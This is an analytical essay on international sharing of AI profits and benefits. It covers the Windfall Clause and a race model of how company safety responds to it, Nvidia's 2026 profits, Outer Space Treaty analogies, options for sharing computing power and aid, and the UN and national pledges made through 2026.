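O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause mainly to promote fairness and stability. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether it could also discourage companies from neglecting safety in a race to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most important aspects of life. They added the clause to an existing mathematical model of such a race.

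In the model, each company has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. The companies differ in capability but share a level of "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing. At 0, a rival's victory is as good as their own, and at 1, it is as bad as the disaster. If the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

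If one company leads another by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If both companies have promised half the prize to good causes, and value a donated dollar at 80 per cent of one they keep, losing is less painful because half the prize goes to those causes whoever wins. Enmity then falls to about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. Although the winner gives away half the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65, because a disaster is much less likely to destroy the prize. The loser's rises from 0.20 to about 0.47.

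Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from joining under a wide range of assumptions, and more often when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. In a typical two-company race, both gain by pledging the whole prize if they value a donated dollar at least about 60 per cent as much as a dollar they keep. Most companies would still prefer to have the clause after learning who is ahead. The exception is a leader so far in front that it can already take full safety precautions, because it gains nothing by sharing.

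However, the effect depends on very large pledges. In the same two-company race, a pledge of 10 per cent, about what the illustrative brackets yield on a $5 trillion profit, raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would block it, as a single objection can block consensus at COPUOS. Without that condition, companies that sign might find it harder to raise money than rivals that don't. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares, which would let a company give new investors a prior claim on the profits.

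### Nvidia and the first threshold

O'Keefe and colleagues found that only the oil company Saudi Aramco made more than 0.1 per cent of gross world product in profit in 2018. It made about $111 billion, while Apple, the most profitable technology company, made about $60 billion.

Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips for AI data centres, has now passed the threshold. It reported net income of $58.3 billion and $59.7 billion for the first two quarters of its 2027 financial year. In the third quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, it earned another $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The nine-month total of $183.3 billion would fall below the threshold only if the world economy were larger than $183 trillion, more than twice its size in 2018.

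If gross world product is taken as a round $120 trillion, the first $120 billion of profit is exempt. A company bound by the clause with a profit of $183.3 billion would owe 1 per cent of the remaining $63.3 billion, or $633 million. Shared equally, that is about $3.3 million for each of the 193 members of the UN. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in the third quarter through dividends and share purchases. It would need an annual profit of $1.2 trillion to reach the 20 per cent rate, nearly five times what it would make this year if the fourth quarter matched the third.

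The true figure would be higher because the clause counts profit before tax. But Nvidia also publishes adjusted accounts, in which its net income for the first two quarters was $18.5 billion lower, and using those would reduce the payment by $185 million. A contract would have to specify which accounts to use. It would also have to specify which companies it covers, because a clause written only for developers of frontier AI might leave out Nvidia, which sells them their chips.

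## Agreements between states to share AI, and where the space analogy fails

The Windfall Clause binds only the companies that sign it, but governments can tax and regulate every AI company on their territory. An agreement between governments could therefore reach companies that would never volunteer. Several writers have proposed the Outer Space Treaty as a model for international agreement on AI, but most of them value it for reasons other than its promise to share benefits.

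### What writers on AI take from the treaty

The best-known advocate is Verity Harding, the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind. Harding's main evidence in *Lessons from history* (2020) is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed at all, in a world at least as dangerous as today's. Harding also admires the treaty's modest scope. The negotiators settled only what they could agree on, which let them put a framework in place before anyone landed on the Moon.

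Harding quotes "the province of all mankind" too, and takes it to mean that space belonged to the world and not to any one nation or company. The drafting record doesn't support that reading. The mistake matters for AI because a treaty that made space common property would be a much stronger precedent for sharing profits than the one states signed. Article VI makes governments responsible for private companies, so Harding is too harsh in saying that the treaty fails to account for them, although the drafters are unlikely to have foreseen a company like SpaceX.

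Harding developed the argument in the book *AI Needs You* (2024), which calls AI "a blank sheet for global norms". The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) considers this an exaggeration and finds space a curious example, because private interests now drive space exploration and Elon Musk, a leading figure in AI, dominates the American programme. It suggests water, sanitation and electricity as better examples of technology that benefits nearly everyone. This is a good objection to the treaty as a model for sharing benefits, but it doesn't address Harding's point about rivals. EU Cyber Direct's *Could Cyber Diplomacy Learn From Outer Space?* challenges that point more directly, judging a binding compromise like the 1967 treaty unlikely in cyberspace.

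Others prefer the treaty's arms limits as a model for AI. The news site Quartz contrasted the treaty's flat ban on military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies with the "mushy" principle, adopted by the OECD group of mostly rich countries, that AI should benefit people and the planet. That contrast does not extend to the benefit clause, which is about as vague as the OECD's principle. Quartz also interviewed Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation, who argued that any treaty on AI would need a permanent body to adjust its rules as the technology changed. The Outer Space Treaty has no such body, and COPUOS, which comes closest, works by consensus.

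Max Scott, a former American diplomat, comes closer to the benefit clause in *Beyond the Space Race*, where he contrasts "province of all mankind" with more recent American language, such as the statement by Scott Pace, who ran the US National Space Council under President Trump, that space is not a "global commons". Max Scott wants investment in internet connections, education and data for poorer countries, but does not propose a treaty duty to provide them.

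Hardly anyone cites Article I as a legal model for sharing the gains from AI, and Wiaterek and Snoeij treat the space precedent as a warning. Moral arguments for sharing tend to rest on other grounds. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to material benefits from advanced technology, not just an opportunity to benefit. One of their five arguments draws on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to share in scientific advancement "and its benefits". They acknowledge that this argument seems to lose its force once people's basic needs are met, and they don't offer a detailed plan for delivering the benefits.

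### What states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that states or companies could share. A leading AI state might have different reasons to share each.

| What is on offer | How to share it | Why a leading AI state might agree | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Pooled or subsidised computing power, training, data | To win support for its security rules and export controls | Someone uses the resources to build a dangerous system |
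| Access to AI systems | Subsidies, export credit, lower prices in poor countries, open models | To gain users for its own companies at a rival's expense | Recipients depend on a service that the provider can cut off |
| Money | Foreign aid from taxes on AI profits, a global fund, dividends from AI shares | To give other states less reason to join a race | Donors don't pay, or governments misuse the money |

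Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because a country can spend it on AI, vaccines or roads. It is also the one rich countries have been least willing to give. The UN has long asked them to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target.

Access is still expensive for the people who need it most, even though it looks cheaper to provide. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less there, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Even a free and reachable system may not work well. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific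 panel on AI reported in November 2026 that there were large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and that users can more easily get round the safety protections in some of them.

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that such agreements are unnecessary. Prices have been falling, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's freely available models. This is a reasonable argument against subsidising chatbots that will soon be cheap anyway. It is a much weaker argument against sharing profits, because the profits go to shareholders even when the product is widely available.

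### A promise of computing power

Suppose a state with a large AI industry signs a treaty to provide 50 poorer countries with $100 million of cloud computing a year, in equal shares. If one AI chip costs $2 an hour to rent, each country gets a million chip-hours, enough to run about 114 chips all year. A university could use them to adapt an existing model to a local language, but not to build a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate of $78 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the whole year's budget for all 50 countries would cover the computing for one such model.

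The promise settles more of the six questions than Article I does. The donor state owes $100 million of computing power, and the duty arises at the start of each year. The drafters would still have to choose the unit carefully. If the price of computing halves, a promise in dollars buys twice as many chip-hours, while a promise in chip-hours costs the donor half as much. The donor could also fulfil a promise in chip-hours with ageing chips.

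The treaty names the recipient countries, but someone must still choose between a ministry, a university and a start-up in each one. If the donor chooses, it can favour its friends. A joint board would be fairer but slower. Developing countries might accept either arrangement, since they would at least know what they were getting, as the members of Intelsat did. Donors might also accept one service at a fixed price more readily than the broad duties to transfer technology in the 1991 draft on space.

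Enforcement is the hardest question. A donor can cut off cloud access within hours, and a recipient with a good legal case may still have no computing power. The donor could limit the damage by paying a year's subsidy in advance to an independent body. Or it could ship the chips themselves, so that it could not cut off access. But it would then find it much harder to see what the recipients were doing with the chips, or to stop someone from using them to develop a weapon.

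### Benefits in exchange for safety

Countries without space programmes had little to offer in return for space technology. They may have more to offer in return for AI, because a dangerous system built or stolen in one country can harm people in others. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits conditional on safety commitments. Their precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

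*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Sharing benefits, through aid or monitored use of an American model, leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged. Giving other countries a say in how the United States develops its best models, or unmonitored access to them, would shift that balance. The distinction matters because benefits alone may secure only small commitments. A country with no frontier AI industry might agree to guard against the spread of AI weapons in exchange for cheap access. China would be unlikely to halt its most advanced work on those terms, since the United States could later break the agreement and leave China with neither the benefits nor a comparable AI industry.

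The essay proposes several ways to make American promises more believable, including international inspection, small reversible steps and valuable assets held by a third party. According to the essay, all of them might fail late in AI development, when the leading country could be powerful enough to break almost any agreement with few consequences. This risk is another reason to make such agreements early, as with the Windfall Clause.

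The parties' safety also depends on what they share. In Bova and colleagues' model of an AI race, sharing money makes the winner more careful, but sharing technology can have the opposite effect because it helps the runner-up catch up. If sharing technology halved the lead in the earlier two-company example and changed nothing else, the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. Dennis and colleagues give a similar warning, citing research which suggests that a narrower gap may lead a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. This is a strong argument against giving a close rival the means to build frontier models, but it hardly applies to letting Malawi use 114 chips.

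The main risk for Malawi is dependence. Once its hospitals and tax offices rely on a foreign AI system, the provider can threaten to withdraw it over a trade dispute or a vote at the UN. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state can also apply pressure by restricting technology that would have spread anyway, then offering to relax the restriction in return for concessions. They also point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which improved security but created a lasting and increasingly contentious inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

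A treaty could reduce the danger of coercion by listing the safety breaches that justify cutting off a recipient and requiring providers to give notice first. But a government misusing the system would keep its access during the notice period. Providers could limit the potential harm by sharing models built for one purpose, such as healthcare, or general models one to three generations behind the best. Both options are sensible, but neither would give a country technological independence.

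Proposals for AI safety treaties have largely developed separately from this debate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and discusses incentives for states to take part, but excludes global inequality because the proposals do not directly apply to it.

### Space and AI compared

Nobody may appropriate space, but companies own their AI models and chips and keep them on some country's territory. This makes sharing AI harder to justify, because a developing country cannot argue that the companies are taking something unowned. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a partial substitute for that argument, which is that every new technology grows from a collective effort they call the "global tree of knowledge". This supports a moral claim to some of the gains from AI but doesn't give anyone legal title to them.

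Private ownership, however, makes it easier to collect money for sharing AI's benefits. A government can tax a data centre whose owner is known, whereas taxing resources on the Moon would first require settling who owns them. Only a few governments would need to agree, but the United States would have to be one of them for the agreement to cover most of the world's AI computing power. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, so an agreement without the United States would cover only about a quarter.

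Lunar ice is gone once a company has turned it into fuel, but any number of people can use copies of the same AI model. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, copying them costs almost nothing. In this respect, AI is closer to the scientific findings that delegates had in mind in 1966, and so easier to share than ice. The computing power to run a model is harder to share, because each answer takes time on a scarce chip that nobody else can use at that moment.

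Governments are reluctant to share space technology or AI because both have military uses, and AI is probably harder to share. A spacefaring state can provide satellite images or telephone links without handing over the rocket, which could also carry a warhead. With a general-purpose AI model, the service itself may help both a doctor and a weapons designer, and nobody can recall the model's weights once they are public. Still, Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions. Rivals can evidently share sensitive information when they face the same danger, so AI tools for detecting epidemics or cyberattacks are a promising place to start.

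Companies play an even larger part in AI than in space. In 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford University's AI Index, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*. A counterpart to Article VI would make each government responsible to the others for its AI companies and require it to authorise and supervise them. A country could then take a complaint about a company to the government responsible for it, and the company could not avoid supervision by refusing to sign an agreement.

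Identifying the responsible government would be harder for AI than for space, though. A rocket takes off from a known site, but a company in one country may train a model in a second and publish it for users in a third to modify. Even identifying that government would not settle how much it owes, which Article I also leaves open.

The timing is also worse for AI. States accepted the benefit clause before anyone was making money from lunar resources, whereas AI companies and their suppliers already make large profits, so a duty to share would affect their shareholders from the first year. States can no longer agree as early as they did for space, though there are now profits to share. Scott adds that AI develops continuously, without milestones as clear as reaching orbit or landing on the Moon. That would make it hard to use a trigger like the Moon Agreement's, which applies when mining is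 about to become feasible. A threshold based on profit or tax revenue would avoid this problem.

### What governments had promised by late 2026

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to help countries build AI capacity, which ruled out compulsory contributions from the start (UN, *Objective 5.9*). The resulting report, published in July (UN, 2025), sorts countries into five tiers of AI readiness. For the lowest two, it says the most realistic start is probably a small amount of local computing power supplemented by cloud services, paid for by domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid because private investors would earn too little. It also reports that 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

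At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion, according to UN News (2026). That is about $15.5 million for each of the UN's 193 members if divided equally. The target is nearly five times the $633 million that Nvidia would owe on nine months' profit at the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates, but no state or company has to contribute. Guterres also said that member states had responded to a call for a network to exchange expertise on AI capacity-building, the South Asian Herald (2026) reported. Exchanging expertise is much closer to what the UN Programme on Space Applications has done since 1971 than to dividing profits.

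The UN also now has a forum for discussing benefit-sharing, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues had suggested might host negotiations on the subject. Its first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, included a presentation of the scientific panel's first report and warnings that whole communities could fall behind, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News, shows that at the end of September developing countries were still calling for a greater role in making the rules.

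Development banks may move faster than diplomats. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. Officials from both met in Abidjan in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026), so it is too early to judge the initiative by its results.

American offers have combined aid with export promotion. In 2024 the Biden administration pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, a thirtieth of Guterres's target. The US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American products, authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. Dennis and colleagues expect that more of this lending would serve American interests, because it helps American companies compete with Chinese ones. A borrower can enforce its loan contract against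 the bank, which gives it a stronger claim than the benefit clause gives states, but it has to repay the loan.

China has put more emphasis on principles and membership. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 names "shared benefits" as a fundamental principle and includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). China can share AI through the organization, but membership alone doesn't entitle a country to any particular amount of computing power or money.

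The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, prepared for COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference in Turkey, is the recent text that most closely resembles the Space Benefits Declaration. It recognises that all countries need inclusive access to finance, data, computing capacity and skills to use AI for climate action and "share its benefits". Its signatories, who include companies and cities as well as governments, affirm that its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations".
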